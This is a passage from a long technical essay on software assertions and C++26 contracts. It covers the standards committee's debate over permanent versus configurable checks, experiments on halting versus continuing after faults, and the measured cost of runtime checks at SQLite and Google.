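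Neațu and colleagues proposed a fix for this in P3911. The group included Sutter and Andrei Alexandrescu, whose speech recogniser dropped failed batches and carried on. They argued that some conditions are so important that a program must not continue if they are false, and they regarded it as a defect in the program if a build setting can disable such a check. They also pointed out that a reader who sees an ordinary `pre` cannot tell whether it does anything without finding out how the program was compiled.

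Without a guaranteed check, a careful programmer has to write the condition twice, once as a contract and once as an `if` in the body that terminates the program. Neațu and colleagues show how the two copies can drift apart with an example in which the contract requires a number to be nonzero but the `if` deliberately tests the wrong condition. Meyer forbids this duplication for similar reasons. Large projects avoid the problem with their own assertion macros that stay on in every build, such as Google's `CHECK` and Mozilla's `MOZ_RELEASE_ASSERT`. These macros show that programmers want permanent checks, but also that they can manage without a change to the language.

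The proposal would have let an author write `pre!` or `pre<terminating>` for a check that always stops the program when it fails, and left ordinary `pre` unchanged. It also addressed a danger like the one in Cro's unchecked builds. Suppose a function requires a nonzero argument, and a caller passes it zero and then prints a message. A compiler that relied on the check stopping the program could delete the print statement. If the function's owner later replaced the permanent check with an ordinary one, a caller compiled earlier would continue without printing anything. The proposal therefore forbade the compiler to assume, when compiling the caller, that a failed check stops the program.

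The committee's language subgroup agreed in November 2025 to look for a solution, but not on what it should be. In February 2026 Ville Voutilainen proposed a larger redesign, P4009. The post *P4009R0*, by standards_digest_2025, summarises the proposal. It appeared on the website of the C++ Alliance, which later campaigned against the draft. An ordinary `pre` would always be enforced, and an author who wanted a configurable check would have to wrap the condition in a library function, as `pre(std::pre(condition))`. Checks would therefore be permanent by default, whereas under P3911 they would be configurable by default.

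By March 2026, none of these proposals had enough support. Neațu then asked in P4043 whether contracts were ready at all, and suggested moving them to C++29 or publishing them separately as a white paper. He was worried partly about teaching, since a programmer who misunderstands the settings may think a check is protecting a program when it isn't. He stressed that he did not oppose contracts as such, and cited the precedent of concepts, another large C++ feature, which the committee removed from C++11 and brought back in refined form for C++20.

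### The case for configurable checks

Joshua Berne, a Bloomberg programmer and one of the main designers of C++26 contracts, thinks of a contract as a statement about the program. In *Assertion-Control Objects*, Berne (2026) writes that a contract in the source code communicates only "This predicate is expected to be true". Somebody outside the code decides whether to check the condition and what to do if it is false. A tool that looks for bugs without running the program can use the same statement.

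This is close to Meyer's position. If a condition holds in every correct program, then changing the setting does not change what the program is supposed to do. The approach also suits libraries, because the developer of a sorting library does not know whether a customer will use it in a video game, a bank or a test machine. If every check were permanent, Khlebnikov and Lakos's data centre could not run checked and unchecked builds of one program on different machines.

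Configurable checks also make it easier to add contracts to old code. Suppose the maintainer of a library that has been in use for 15 years adds a precondition that should always have been there. Some users may have been violating it for years without noticing any harm. If the check is permanent, their programs may start to crash after a routine update. With observe, they can find the violations first and then switch to enforce. An author who knows this will probably add more preconditions, just as Abrahams argued that programmers write more assertions when they know they can remove them.

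Berne (2025), in *Controlling Contract-Assertion Properties*, accepts that many important uses require more control in the source code, and proposes labels that an author could attach to a contract to influence how the program evaluates it. He planned these for a later version of C++. The two sides therefore agreed that authors should eventually be able to write permanent checks. They disagreed about whether contracts could reasonably be released without this ability, in the hope that C++29 would add it.

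The underlying question is who knows enough to decide. A library's author knows what will happen inside the library if a condition is false, such as whether memory will be overwritten, and so can often say more about the damage that makes up *C* in the inequality. The program's owner knows much more about *S*, including how serious a crash would be and whether a second machine can take over. Romania's argument is strongest where continuing is so dangerous that the owner's circumstances hardly matter, for instance if an attacker could use the bug to take control of the machine. For a condition such as "this list has no duplicates", the owner should probably decide.

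A permanent check also causes problems if its condition is wrong. If a library's author marks a mistaken condition as permanent, every program that uses the library will stop whenever that condition is false, and the program's owner can't turn the check off without changing the library. Under the configurable design, the owner could switch to observe and wait for a correction. Authors should therefore reserve permanent checks for conditions they are very sure of.

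### The C++ Alliance and the failed ballot

In late March 2026 the language subgroup voted 45 to 7 against P4044, another paper written in response to Romania's comment. The tally doesn't show how many of the 45 opposed permanent checks and how many disliked this version or thought it came too late. Days later, as Sutter reported in *C++26 is done!* (2026), the committee completed C++26 and sent it to ISO for its approval ballot, with contracts still configurable.

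The C++ Alliance then asked national bodies to vote No. Falco, Voutilainen and colleagues (2026) argued in *Returning C++26 for the Evaluation It Skipped* (P4238) that the committee had approved contracts through a long series of small votes without recording why it had overruled those strongly opposed. They admitted that the committee had broken no rules, but said that a country could vote No because the design was not ready, whatever it thought of the procedure.

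Some of their evidence is weaker than they suggest. They say that a "divided room" kept contracts by default when a motion to remove them failed in February 2025, but their own figures show 17 people for removal and 60 against. Their complaint that the design lacks practical experience is stronger. They quote Bjarne Stroustrup, the creator of C++, who called the model "novel, unique, untried, untested, and unimplemented". According to wrocpp's *C++26 Contracts*, version 16.1 of the GCC compiler does implement contracts behind an option. People can therefore experiment with them, but that doesn't show how the design works in large programs that customers depend on, which Finland's comment and Voutilainen had asked about.

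A draft passes if at least two thirds of the votes are in favour and no more than a quarter are against. With 26 countries voting, seven No votes would be enough to send it back. Every new version of C++ from C++11 to C++23 had passed unanimously, but C++26 did not pass. Sutter (2026) writes in *C++26 is done (again)!* that the result surprised nearly everyone. Five national bodies that had not previously raised concerns about contracts voted against the draft because of contracts.

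The ballot failed although the committee had voted 114 to 12 in March, with 3 abstentions, to finish C++26 with contracts in it. The two votes are not comparable, because more than a hundred people take part in a committee vote, while each country has one vote in the ballot. Sutter denies that the committee ignored the critics. It had discussed their papers at the last four meetings of the original C++26 cycle, often for several days, and had adopted some fixes. By the autumn, the defenders had their own paper, *Do not remove Contracts from C++26*, which is listed in the notes to ADSP: The Podcast's *Episode 312* (2026).

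The committee met again in Búzios, Brazil, in November 2026 and spent most of the week on the ballot comments. It refused to remove contracts, but it adopted a label for permanent checks, which several national bodies had said was their main request. Berne wrote the proposal, P4451, in a similar spirit to Romania's. In C++26 the bank's withdrawal function could now begin like this:

```cpp
using namespace std::contracts::controls;

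void withdraw(int amount)
    pre<enforced>(amount <= balance)   // no setting can disable this
    pre(history_is_complete());        // depends on the build
```

If the first condition is false, the program will not continue past it, whatever the settings for the other contracts. The second is an ordinary contract, so any of the four semantics may apply to it. This meets Romania's request without adopting P4009's reversed default, so a programmer who writes plain `pre` still gets no such guarantee.

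The committee approved the revised draft by 111 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. Sutter expects a second ISO ballot, followed by publication. As of December 2026, the technical work on C++26 is therefore complete, but the standard is unpublished and the national bodies must still approve the label for permanent checks.

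## Stopping or carrying on: defensive and offensive programming tested by experiment

A check that no setting can disable is worth having only if stopping is better than carrying on. Defensive and offensive programmers disagree about whether it is, and researchers have tested parts of both positions by running faulty programs and recording what happened.

### An account without a savings plan

Suppose the bank has a program that pays interest once a month. Each account record contains a pointer to a savings plan, which holds the yearly interest rate. A pointer is a value that tells the program where in memory to find something, and a null pointer leads nowhere. The routine that opens an account always sets the pointer, so it should never be null. A defensive programmer might still write this in C:

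```c
long monthly_interest(Account *a) {
    if (a->plan == NULL)
        return 0;
    return a->balance * a->plan->rate / 1200;
}
```

An offensive programmer would write this:

```c
long monthly_interest(Account *a) {
    assert(a->plan != NULL);
    return a->balance * a->plan->rate / 1200;
}
```

With a valid plan, both versions give the same answer. A balance of £12,000 at 3 percent a year earns £30 a month.

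Now somebody adds a routine to move accounts between branches, but forgets to copy the pointer. In the defensive program, a moved account earns no interest. Zero is a valid amount of interest, so the program adds it to the balance and prints it on the statement. After a year the customer is £360 short, and another program has sent the wrong total to the tax office. When the customer complains, the programmer who investigates finds that `monthly_interest` did what its author intended, so she has to trace the error back to the transfer. The bank then has to correct a year of balances, statements and tax forms for every account that moved.

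The offensive program stops at the first moved account and prints the line number. The transfer is recent, so the bug is fairly easy to find, and no customer has received a wrong statement. But if this is account 40,001 out of 100,000, then 60,000 customers don't get their interest that night, though most of their accounts are fine. Restarting the program doesn't help, because it stops at the same account, and a run that starts from the beginning could pay the first 40,000 customers twice.

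Much of the trouble with the defensive version comes from returning zero, which nobody can distinguish from a real result. If the routine returned a special value meaning "no answer", the calling code could skip the account, list it for a person to examine, and pay everybody else. Substituting a value is also harmless if nothing later depends on it, as when a letter leaves out a missing middle name.

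In *Let It Crash Except When You Shouldn't*, Vinoski shares Meyer's objections to defensive code and adds that programmers rarely finish or properly test their error handling. These are good arguments against the defensive `if`, but they don't solve the problem for the 60,000 customers.

### What makes halting affordable

Jim Gray worked at Tandem Computers, which sold machines to customers who could not tolerate long outages. Gray (1985), in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, recommended building software from "fail-fast" modules, which either work correctly or detect the fault, signal it and stop. (Confusingly, he called this "defensive programming", because each module checks its inputs, intermediate results and data. It is what other programmers call offensive.)

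A system made of such modules might seem likely to stop all the time. Gray's answer was to make each stop very short. The usual formula is

availability = time between failures / (time between failures + time to repair)

Gray described a conventional system that fails every two weeks and takes 90 minutes to restore, so it is available 99.6 percent of the time. If a spare took over within one second, the system could fail just as often and be available more than 99.9999 percent of the time. In the inequality from Hoare's side of the debate, the spare reduces *S*, the harm from stopping, so more checks become worth keeping.

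The spare in Gray's design is a second process, meaning a running program with its own memory that other processes cannot overwrite. This backup takes over if the primary process stops. Having both execute the same instructions at the same time would be useless, because they would hit the same bug together. In the version Gray preferred, the backup starts with none of the primary's state and relies on transactions to undo any unfinished work.

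A transaction is a group of changes that the system applies completely or not at all. The bank could make each interest payment a transaction that adds the money and marks the account as paid for the month. If the primary halts halfway through, the system undoes the unfinished payment and the backup resumes with that account, so no account receives the interest twice.

But the backup will hit the same null pointer and stop as well. A second attempt helps only if the fault goes away, as it may if two processes accessed the same data at an unlucky moment. Gray called such faults Heisenbugs, and faults that recur every time Bohrbugs. He conjectured that most bugs left in mature software are Heisenbugs, because testing has removed the others. To check this, he examined the error logs of the spooler, the program that manages printing, on several dozen systems. Of 132 software faults, only one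 also stopped the backup.

This figure comes from one well-tested program, and the logs could only include faults that a check had detected. Gray also cited a study of IBM's MVS/XA operating system, where recovery routines succeeded 76 percent of the time. Chandra and Chen (2000), in *Whither Generic Recovery from Application Faults?*, classified bugs from the reports of three widely used open-source programs and found that most would recur on a retry. Bug reports probably contain too many Bohrbugs, since reproducible bugs are easier to report. Still, a team with a young program should not expect anything close to Gray's 131 out of 132.

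Erlang, a programming language designed for telephone systems, takes another approach to recurring bugs. Joe Armstrong, one of its designers, described it in his doctoral thesis, *Making reliable distributed systems in the presence of software errors* (2003). Vinoski quotes its rules, which include "Let it crash" and "Do not program defensively". A worker process does the job and terminates if it can't. A separate process, called a supervisor, detects the termination and determines what happens next.

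According to a mailing-list post, *Let some other process fix the error (Long)*, the designers chose independent processes to keep each programmer's errors within that programmer's own processes, not for efficiency. They expected large teams to write millions of lines of code with many mistakes. The post also recommends trying something simpler when the original task fails. For the bank, this would mean adding the account to a list for manual payment. The worker still halts at the null pointer, but the other customers are paid.

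*Crash-Only Software* (Candea and Fox, 2003) takes the idea further, with programs that can stop only by crashing and start only by recovering. Other parts of the system retry any request that a crash interrupts, so users may not notice. In a post on the paper, Batchelder (2004) explains that crashing and rebooting is faster than shutting down cleanly and rebooting, and that a robust system has to be able to recover from a crash anyway. The design also partly addresses the concern of Khlebnikov and Lakos, who distrust recovery code because it rarely runs. A crash-only program runs its recovery code at every start, so a mistake in that code has a good chance of showing up early.

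All of these designs need their parts to be separated. An Erlang user comparing the approaches in *Let some other process fix the error (Long)* noted that each restartable Java component in Candea and Fox's work had to run in its own operating-system process. The designs also need uncorrupted data to restart from, and Armstrong's lecture slides (2017) list stable storage as a requirement. If the branch transfer has already saved the null pointer in the account record, every restart will load it again. Chandra and Chen (2002), in *The Impact of Recovery Mechanisms on the Likelihood of Saving Corrupted State*, distinguish recovery systems written for a particular program from generic ones. Generic systems save a program's state without interpreting the data, so they cannot detect that a plan is missing.

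### Faults injected into a database

Halting protects saved data only if the program stops before it writes something wrong. In 1998, two researchers at the University of Michigan measured how often a faulty program stops in time. They used Postgres, a large database program with many error checks. Postgres normally printed a warning and continued after a minor error, but the researchers made it halt after any warning.

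The researchers ran Postgres on a simulated computer so they could repeat a run exactly. For each test, they compared a run without faults to one with faults, usually five. They tested 13 types of fault with 50 runs each, or 650 runs in all. They counted only runs in which the program reached a fault.

Some faults flipped random bits in memory, and others changed or deleted individual machine instructions. The largest group imitated programming mistakes. For example, the researchers changed "less than" to "less than or equal to", deleted the instruction that gives a variable its first value, released memory that the program was still using, or made a copying routine copy too much.

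Of the 650 runs, 55 percent halted after Postgres or the operating system detected an error, 44 percent ran to the end, and 1 percent went into an endless loop. In 46 runs, or 7 percent, the final files on disk matched no checkpoint of the correct run. The researchers describe these as runs in which Postgres halted too late, which would mean that about one halt in eight came after the damage.

When the researchers undid the writes of unfinished transactions, the number of runs with corrupted files fell from 46 to 15. Most of the bad data had therefore come from the transaction in progress when the program stopped. The remaining errors had gone undetected for much longer. The median run executed 4.3 million instructions between reaching a fault and ending, compared with 24.5 million for the runs that transactions could not repair.

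These results support halting early and using transactions, but the researchers didn't test what would have happened if Postgres had carried on after its warnings. The results are also relevant to the old newsgroup claim that many errors fade away. In nearly half the runs, the program finished, apparently without leaving corrupted files. However, the researchers compared only what was on disk, and a user could have received a wrong answer to a query in a run that left every file intact.

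### Checks written by 24 programmers

A program can't halt in time if its checks miss the error. For *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection* (1990), Nancy Leveson and colleagues asked 24 programmers to write checks for an aerospace program. Each first wrote checks from the specification alone, then added more to an existing version of the code.

The researchers compared these self-checks with voting, in which several independently written versions of a program process the same input and a disagreement reveals an error. The self-checks exposed faults that voting among 28 versions on a million random inputs had missed. Leveson and colleagues attributed this to the checks' access to intermediate values, since voting compares only final results. Several versions can also agree on a wrong answer, because separate teams tend to make similar mistakes.

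But the quality of the checks varied greatly between programmers. Some sensible checks missed errors because they were in the wrong place, and there were many false alarms. Checks based on the specification alone did worse than the combination of both kinds. This weakens the case for halting at every failed check. The *f* in the inequality was clearly above zero, and a programmer who writes poor checks may raise it without catching many bugs. A fair comparison for a particular team would use the checks its own members write, after testing has removed the obvious false alarms.

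### Servers that continued past memory errors

Rinard, Cadar and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing Server Availability and Security Through Failure-Oblivious Computing*, tested the opposite policy. They built a C compiler that adds a check to memory accesses. If the program tries to write outside a block of memory, the added code discards the value. If the program tries to read outside a block, it makes up a value. In both cases the program continues.

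The made-up values run through the small whole numbers, with zero and one appearing most often. They vary because one of the test programs contained a loop that searched past the end of a block for a slash. Always supplying zero would have been simpler, but the loop would never have ended.

The researchers chose five widely used programs with known memory errors and compiled each in three ways. The standard version had no added checks, the second version stopped at the first memory error, and the failure-oblivious version continued. In the standard versions, the errors corrupted memory, which usually crashed the program and in Sendmail's case apparently let an attacker run code of his own. The other two behaved as follows:

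| Program | Version that stopped | Version that continued |
|---|---|---|
| Pine (mail reader) | Exited while loading the mailbox | Shortened one sender's details in the message list |
| Apache (web server) | Lost one process and started another | Answered the request correctly |
| Sendmail (mail delivery) | Exited at start-up | Rejected the attacker's address as too long |
| Midnight Commander (file manager) | Exited on opening a certain archive | Displayed a link in the archive as broken |
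| Mutt (mail reader) | Exited before the user could do anything | Failed to open one folder, but opened others |

The researchers also used the continuing versions for their own work. Apache served their project's website for nine months, with about 400 outside requests a day, and nobody complained. Sendmail handled hundreds of thousands of messages over several days while the researchers repeatedly attacked it.

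Restarting would not have helped most of the versions that stopped. Pine exited again because the message that triggered the error was still in the mailbox, and Midnight Commander exited whenever its configuration file contained a blank line. These are Bohrbugs, like the missing savings plan. Apache could restart its processes, but this took time. When the researchers flooded it with requests that triggered the error, the version that continued served pages at about 5.7 times the rate of the version that stopped.

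This is the best experimental evidence for carrying on, but it doesn't support removing checks. The version that carried on needed a check to detect each bad write and discard it. Attackers could exploit only the version without checks.

Rinard and colleagues also aimed for acceptable results, which may not be correct. Midnight Commander apparently failed to find the linked file even when it had the right name, so it could tell a user that a good link was broken. Most people would still prefer this silent failure to a file manager that won't open.

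### How far an error can travel

The programs in the Postgres and failure-oblivious experiments differ in what happens after an error, which can explain why the results seem to conflict. Rinard and colleagues use the term "error propagation distance" for how far the effects of an error spread through later work. A typical server finishes one request before moving on to the next, so if Sendmail mishandles one address, the next message is unaffected. Discarding bad writes also keeps the distance short, because an error in one block of memory can't corrupt another.

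A wrong balance saved to a database affects every later calculation that uses it, and restarting the program won't correct it. If the bank compiled the interest program with the failure-oblivious compiler and no assertion, reading the rate through the null pointer would produce a made-up number. If that number were 1, the customer would receive £10 instead of £30, and next month's interest would be calculated from the wrong balance. In one respect this is even worse than the defensive version, because a payment of £10 looks more plausible than no payment.

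Rinard and colleagues make the same distinction. They expect their method to be less suitable for numerical programs, where a single error can affect much of the result, and for programs that can conveniently stop and wait for help. They also advise against using it during development, partly because programmers might become careless if the method covers up their mistakes. Their compiler can log the errors, though they admit that making errors less harmful weakens the incentive to fix them.

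Carrying on did little harm in these servers, so *C* in the inequality was small, while stopping could leave somebody unable to read any mail. For a database, *C* is large, and transactions and a spare can make *S* small. A database engineer interviewed by ACM Queue similarly recommended failing fast mainly for systems with persistent state, which is data that outlasts the running program.

The choice between stopping and carrying on can also vary within a single program. A mail reader can reasonably shorten a sender's name on the screen and continue, but if it finds an impossible value while rewriting the mailbox file, it should stop before it saves anything.

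### What injected faults show about real bugs

With injected faults, unlike ordinary failures, researchers know exactly what went wrong and when, have a correct run for comparison, and can collect hundreds of cases without waiting years. The method is therefore well suited to tracing how errors spread and to comparing two designs on the same faults. The drop from 46 corrupted runs to 15 is convincing because both counts come from the same 650 runs.

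The 7 percent is much less informative about other programs. It is an average over 13 fault types that the researchers chose to weight equally. Off-by-one errors corrupted the files in 8 of 50 runs, while faults in locking, which should stop two processes from changing the same data at once, did so in none. A program whose real bugs were mostly of one type would have a different average. With only 50 runs per type, some of the differences between types could also be due to chance.

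We also can't use injected faults to estimate *p*, the number of times a year a real bug would make an assertion false. The Michigan researchers put the faults in themselves and ignored runs that never reached one, whereas the bugs that remain after testing are mostly ones that ordinary runs don't reach. Some real bugs are misunderstandings, as when a programmer thinks the bank charges a fee on every withdrawal and writes both the code and its postcondition accordingly. Deleting or altering instructions in a correct program doesn't reproduce that kind of mistake very well, because the program may still contain a check, written by somebody who understood the task, that catches the injected fault.

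The five programs in the failure-oblivious experiment had real bugs, which avoids some of these problems, but the researchers chose them for their known memory errors. They initially targeted only errors that wrote too much data into a block of memory. A wrong interest rate or a forgotten transfer would not have triggered any of the added checks, and all three versions would have carried on.

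## What live checks cost to run

In the inequality from Hoare's side of the debate, *k* is the yearly cost of running a check. It is the easiest term to measure, because a team can compare the same work with and without the check. The best-known figures range from an overhead of a third of one percent to a program that runs three times slower, so it helps to know what a check makes the computer do.

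### Where the time goes

To run `assert(amount > 0)`, the processor compares `amount` with zero and then branches, either continuing or jumping to the code that reports a failure. Processors predict which way a branch will go, and since a correct assertion never fails, the prediction is nearly always right and the check adds almost no time. CoffeeBeforeArch points out in *Disabling Asserts* that the extra instructions still take up space in the instruction cache (a small, fast memory for code) and in the pipeline, where the processor works on several instructions at once.

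An assertion can also prevent the compiler from speeding up the code around it. A compiler can often translate a loop that copies a million numbers into instructions that move eight at a time. If the loop asserts something about each number, the program has to be able to stop at any of them, so compilers often produce code that copies them one by one. Losing the speed-up may slow the program more than the comparisons themselves do. If the condition concerns the whole loop, such as both arrays being long enough, the programmer can avoid this slowdown by asserting it once before the loop starts.

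A live check also has to evaluate its condition, and that work has no upper limit. In August 2008 a SQLite developer changed the code to stop "doing IO purely to check assert() constraints" (danielk1977 (2008), in *Check-in [fb26ae7239]*). Those checks had required disk accesses, which take vastly longer than a comparison.

Deleting an assertion doesn't always remove the work of computing its condition. CoffeeBeforeArch's program ran 5 to 15 percent faster without its assertions, but setting `NDEBUG` was not enough, because the function call that supplied the condition stayed in the program. The same can happen when programmers follow Khlebnikov and Lakos's advice to store a result in a variable and assert the variable. That advice is right when the program needs the result, but when only the assertion uses it, it is better to put the call inside the assertion, provided the call has no side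 effects.

### A bounds check and a sortedness check

A bounds check, like the subscript checks in Hoare's Algol compiler, takes at most two comparisons regardless of the array's length, while checking that an array of *n* items is sorted takes *n* − 1 comparisons.

The binary search from the 2008 newsgroup thread needs about log₂ *n* comparisons. The table below shows the effect of adding each kind of check to one search. It counts one bounds comparison per step, since compilers can usually combine the tests for the two ends.

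| Items | Comparisons in the search | With bounds checks | With a sortedness check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 14 | 106 |
| 10,000 | 14 | 28 | 10,013 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 40 | 1,000,019 |

Suppose each comparison takes a billionth of a second. With a million items and a sortedness check, a search takes about a thousandth of a second, so a server that receives 1,000 searches a second can do nothing else and slowly falls behind. With bounds checks instead, the same 1,000 searches take 40 millionths of a second in total. Even that figure is probably too high, because the processor can predict the result of a bounds check much more reliably than which half of the table holds the item.

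*GotW #99* (Sutter, 2021) puts these two kinds of condition at opposite ends of a scale of running time. Testing that `min` is no greater than `max` takes so little time that speed will hardly ever be a reason to disable the test. Sutter expects programmers to leave a sortedness test off in production, and probably off by default in testing too, until they are hunting a particular bug.

That is right for a search, but the same test adds little running time in other places. Sorting a million items takes roughly 20 million comparisons, so a sortedness check at the end of the sorting routine adds about 5 percent. If the program sorts the table overnight and searches it all day, the check takes a thousandth of a second per day. But it won't detect changes to the table after the sort.

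The invariant in the bank account's `withdraw` adds up the whole transaction history, so each withdrawal takes a little longer than the one before. Over an account's first 10,000 withdrawals, the program does about 50 million additions for this check. A tester whose accounts have ten transactions each won't notice the slowdown.

For the same reason, Eiffel's monitoring levels have no fixed overhead. Conditions in Eiffel can call functions, and *ET* gives the example of a condition that a graph (a set of points joined by links) contains no cycle. Testing this can mean visiting the entire graph. If the condition is a class invariant, the `invariant` level tests it at the start and finish of every call from outside, so a routine that adds a single link can cause the entire graph to be visited twice. At the same level, a class whose only invariant is that a balance isn't negative requires two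 comparisons per call. Any single percentage for a level's overhead is therefore an average over the particular classes measured.

### SQLite's assertions

According to its documentation, SQLite runs about three times slower with assertions enabled, because many of them are in parts of the code where speed matters. The documentation doesn't name the workload behind this figure. To measure performance, the developers count the processor cycles used by a test program that executes about 30,000 database commands. They leave the debugging option off for these measurements because, according to SQLite, it inserts thousands of assertions.

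The developers use `assert` only when they have a proof that the condition is always true. When they only believe it, they use `ALWAYS` or `NEVER`, which keep a fallback in the release build. Version 3.22.0, from January 2018, contained 5,290 uses of `assert`, 88 of `ALWAYS` and 63 of `NEVER`, so the release build drops about 97 percent of these checks and keeps the 151 that the developers are less sure of.

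SQLite's developers want an `assert` to state a condition that readers can rely on while working out what the code does. An assertion suits this purpose better than a comment because the tests have executed it in hundreds of millions of cases, whereas a comment may have been out of date for years. The developers consider it a misuse of `assert` to add one as a safety net against one's own mistakes.

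SQLite's developers also remove assertions for a reason unrelated to speed. They want the version they deliver to achieve complete MC/DC, a demanding standard of testing in which each condition in a decision must come out both true and false and must be shown to affect the result. An assertion that has been proved true can never come out false, so a build that contains assertions cannot meet the standard. The developers run their tests on three builds, one with live assertions, one for measuring coverage and the release build, and require the same answers from all three. This would also expose an assertion whose condition has a side effect that the program needs.

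Few projects test to this standard, so few can use the argument. The threefold slowdown doesn't generalize well either. SQLite's programmers knew that the release build would leave out their assertions, so they had no reason to make them fast. This fits Abrahams and Harris's point in the newsgroup that people check more when they can remove the checks later. A team that has always shipped its assertions would already have noticed the slow ones. The figure is a fair warning to a team that wants to enable thousands of assertions written for testing all at once.

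### Google's hardened C++ library

The most useful production figures come from Google, which turned on checks in libc++, a widely used version of the C++ standard library. The hardened library checks that each access to a `vector` (an array that can grow) is within bounds, and it stops a program that tries to read an empty `optional` (a value that may be absent). Programmers who use these types don't have to write the checks themselves.

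Yasuda (2025), in *Safety at Scale*, admits that Google's engineers had expected bounds checking to add too much overhead for production. The overhead averaged 0.30 percent, far below the ten percent that Hoare would have accepted. According to Google's *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024), it is low partly because the compiler removes redundant checks. For example, if a loop counts from zero to the length of a `vector`, the compiler can often determine that every access is in range. The engineers also removed an unnecessary check from the library, which reduced the average overhead from 0.35 to 0.30 percent.

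Regehr, in *Memory Safe C/C++*, lists a possible reason why people overestimate the slowdown from such checks, or at least act as if they did. The slowdown is immediate, while the harm from a security hole comes later, if at all.

Google introduced the checks first in tests, then in pre-production systems, then in a few live services and finally, in 2024, across its whole infrastructure, including Search, Gmail and YouTube. Yasuda reports on the order of 1,000 bugs at each of three stages: tests, pre-production and full production. These numbers are rough, and Google reports hundreds of bugs in the test stage and more than 1,000 overall. Some of the bugs had been in the code for over a decade.

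This is strong evidence for the lifejacket argument's second premise, that some bugs survive testing. Google had run the same checks in its tests and then in pre-production, and still found many new bugs when it ran them in live services. A company with weaker tests would presumably find more per line of code.

Google also reports that segmentation faults fell by 30 percent. A segmentation fault is a crash in which the operating system stops a program for touching memory it may not use. Google credits the drop to fixing bugs that the checks had found. That is plausible, but a hardened check stops the program before the bad access, so some crashes may now be counted as failed checks instead of segmentation faults. A before-and-after comparison over several months also can't separate the effect of the checks from that of other changes. The total number of crashes would be more convincing evidence.

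The engineers' latest account, *Practical Security in Production* (Dionne, Shavrick and Varlamov, ACM Queue, 2025), covers Google's collaboration with Apple on the library and the benefits of running the checks in production instead of only before release. Sutter repeats the average overhead of 0.3 percent and says that the hardened library now runs across Apple's platforms as well as Google's services. C++26 makes such checks part of the standard. Dargo's *C++26* (2026) explains that all three major versions of the library already had hardened modes, but they differed from one another, and that the standardised checks are the first use of the new contracts.

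Other large C++ programs that mostly use standard types will probably slow down only slightly too. But 0.3 percent is an average over about 100,000 services, and a program that spends most of its time picking items out of arrays could slow down much more. Google left a very small number of components unhardened and, after review, allowed unchecked accesses in a handful of places where speed is critical. It also used profile-guided optimisation, in which the compiler uses records of earlier runs to decide which code to make fast, though Google says the overhead stays low without this. The figure is almost no help in estimating the overhead of assertions that programmers write by hand, which can be as slow as the account's invariant.

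The percentage also has to be converted into money before it can go into the inequality. An overhead of 0.3 percent is £30 a year for a company that spends £10,000 a year on servers, and £3 million for one that spends £1 billion. Google says that the rollout required a substantial commitment of computing resources. The larger company also has more to lose from bugs, since it runs the same ones on many more machines.

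### Keeping some of the checks

One compromise is to leave fast checks on everywhere and run slow ones only in testing. LLVM's *[RFC] Hardening in libc++* proposes four modes for the library. The default mode has no checks that slow the program down. The hardened mode adds a minimal set of low-overhead checks that are important for security, and two debugging modes add more.

Checks can also be chosen by the severity of the bugs they catch. Sutter suggests that an operating system component might need live checks for every out-of-bounds access and other potential security bugs, but not for less serious kinds. In the inequality, this means keeping the checks where *C*, the harm from continuing, is largest. Overhead and severity usually both favor keeping bounds checks, but they conflict for checks on use-after-free errors, in which a program returns a piece of memory and then goes on using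 it. Attackers exploit these errors too, but Yasuda says that checking for them at run time still has several times the overhead of bounds checking.

Developers can still run slow checks in production by sampling them. Ben Liblit and colleagues proposed in 2003 that each user's copy of a program run a small random fraction of its checks and send the results to the developers. Making a random choice before each check would take about as long as a fast check, so the program instead picks a random number of checks to skip and counts down to the next one it runs.

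Suppose a million people each search their own million-item table ten times a day. Checking that the table is sorted in one search out of 1,000 would add about 1,000 comparisons to the average search, which otherwise needs only 20. To keep the added work to 1 percent, the program can run the check in only one search out of five million, or about twice a day across all users. If an update scrambles everybody's table, the developers will probably hear of it within a day. If a bug scrambles the table of one user in 10,000, they can expect to wait nearly 14 years.

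Sampling therefore suits programs with a great many users and bugs that affect a fair share of them. It protects hardly anyone while a bug is occurring, because nearly all searches in a scrambled table still run unchecked. But it can reveal bugs and help estimate *p*, the number of times a year that a bug makes the condition false. If the program runs only one in every 1,000 checks, and four fail in a year because of a bug, *p* is probably in the thousands.

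Google uses GWP-ASan, a tool that works on this principle. It selects a small random share of a program's memory requests and places that memory where the hardware will stop any access after the program has freed it, as well as many accesses outside its bounds. Yasuda used the tool's production reports to evaluate a set of improved compiler warnings and found that they would have prevented about 17 percent of the use-after-free errors. In Khlebnikov and Lakos's data centre, a few machines always run the checked build, so the sampling is by machine instead of by check. That is simpler to set up, but every request that reaches one of those machines is slowed by the full set of checks.

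### When the compiler relies on a deleted check

Cro's unchecked builds go the other way, by turning a deleted check into an assumption. Here is a routine in C that looks up the fee for one of four kinds of transaction:

```c
long fee_for(int kind) {
    assert(kind >= 0 && kind < 4);
    if (kind < 0 || kind >= 4)
        return STANDARD_FEE;
    return fees[kind];
}
```

The code combines an assertion with a fallback, as in Sutter's example. Now a bug elsewhere passes in 7. If the assertion is live, the program stops. If `NDEBUG` has deleted it, the `if` catches the bad value and the customer pays the standard fee. But if the compiler is allowed to assume that the asserted condition is true, it can infer that the `if` never applies and remove it. The program then reads past the end of the table and charges whatever number it finds there. The customer would have been better off without the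 assertion, and the program has saved only the time it takes to test `kind`.

Without the fallback, deleting the assertion and assuming it true would have had the same result, since both builds would have read past the end of the table. Cro's view that the two are about equally dangerous is therefore much more plausible for code without a second safeguard than for code with one.

Compilers can do something similar without any assertion. C doesn't define the behavior of a program that reads outside an array, so a compiler may assume that this never happens. If `fee_for` read `fees[kind]` first and tested `kind` afterwards, the compiler could drop the test as redundant. In a comment on LWN, a Linux news site, a reader mentions cases where a compiler removed a bounds check or the code that erases a secret.

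None of the four evaluation semantics in C++26 turns a contract into an assumption. Citadel Securities' *How C++26 Contracts Improve Correctness Without Sacrificing Performance* (2026) summarises a talk by the C++ specialist Timur Doumler for an industry that competes on speed. It notes that an ignored contract adds no run-time overhead, but calls the enforce semantic the recommended default.

Assumptions can also undo hardening. Suppose `fees` is a hardened `vector` with four items, and a team's release build turns assertions into assumptions. The library's bounds check tests whether `kind` is less than 4, but the compiler already assumes that it is, so it can remove the library's check along with the `if`. The team may believe it has bounds checking everywhere at an overhead of a third of a percent, when its own assertions have removed the checks in the places where somebody thought the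 index was worth checking.

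## What code studies and project rules show

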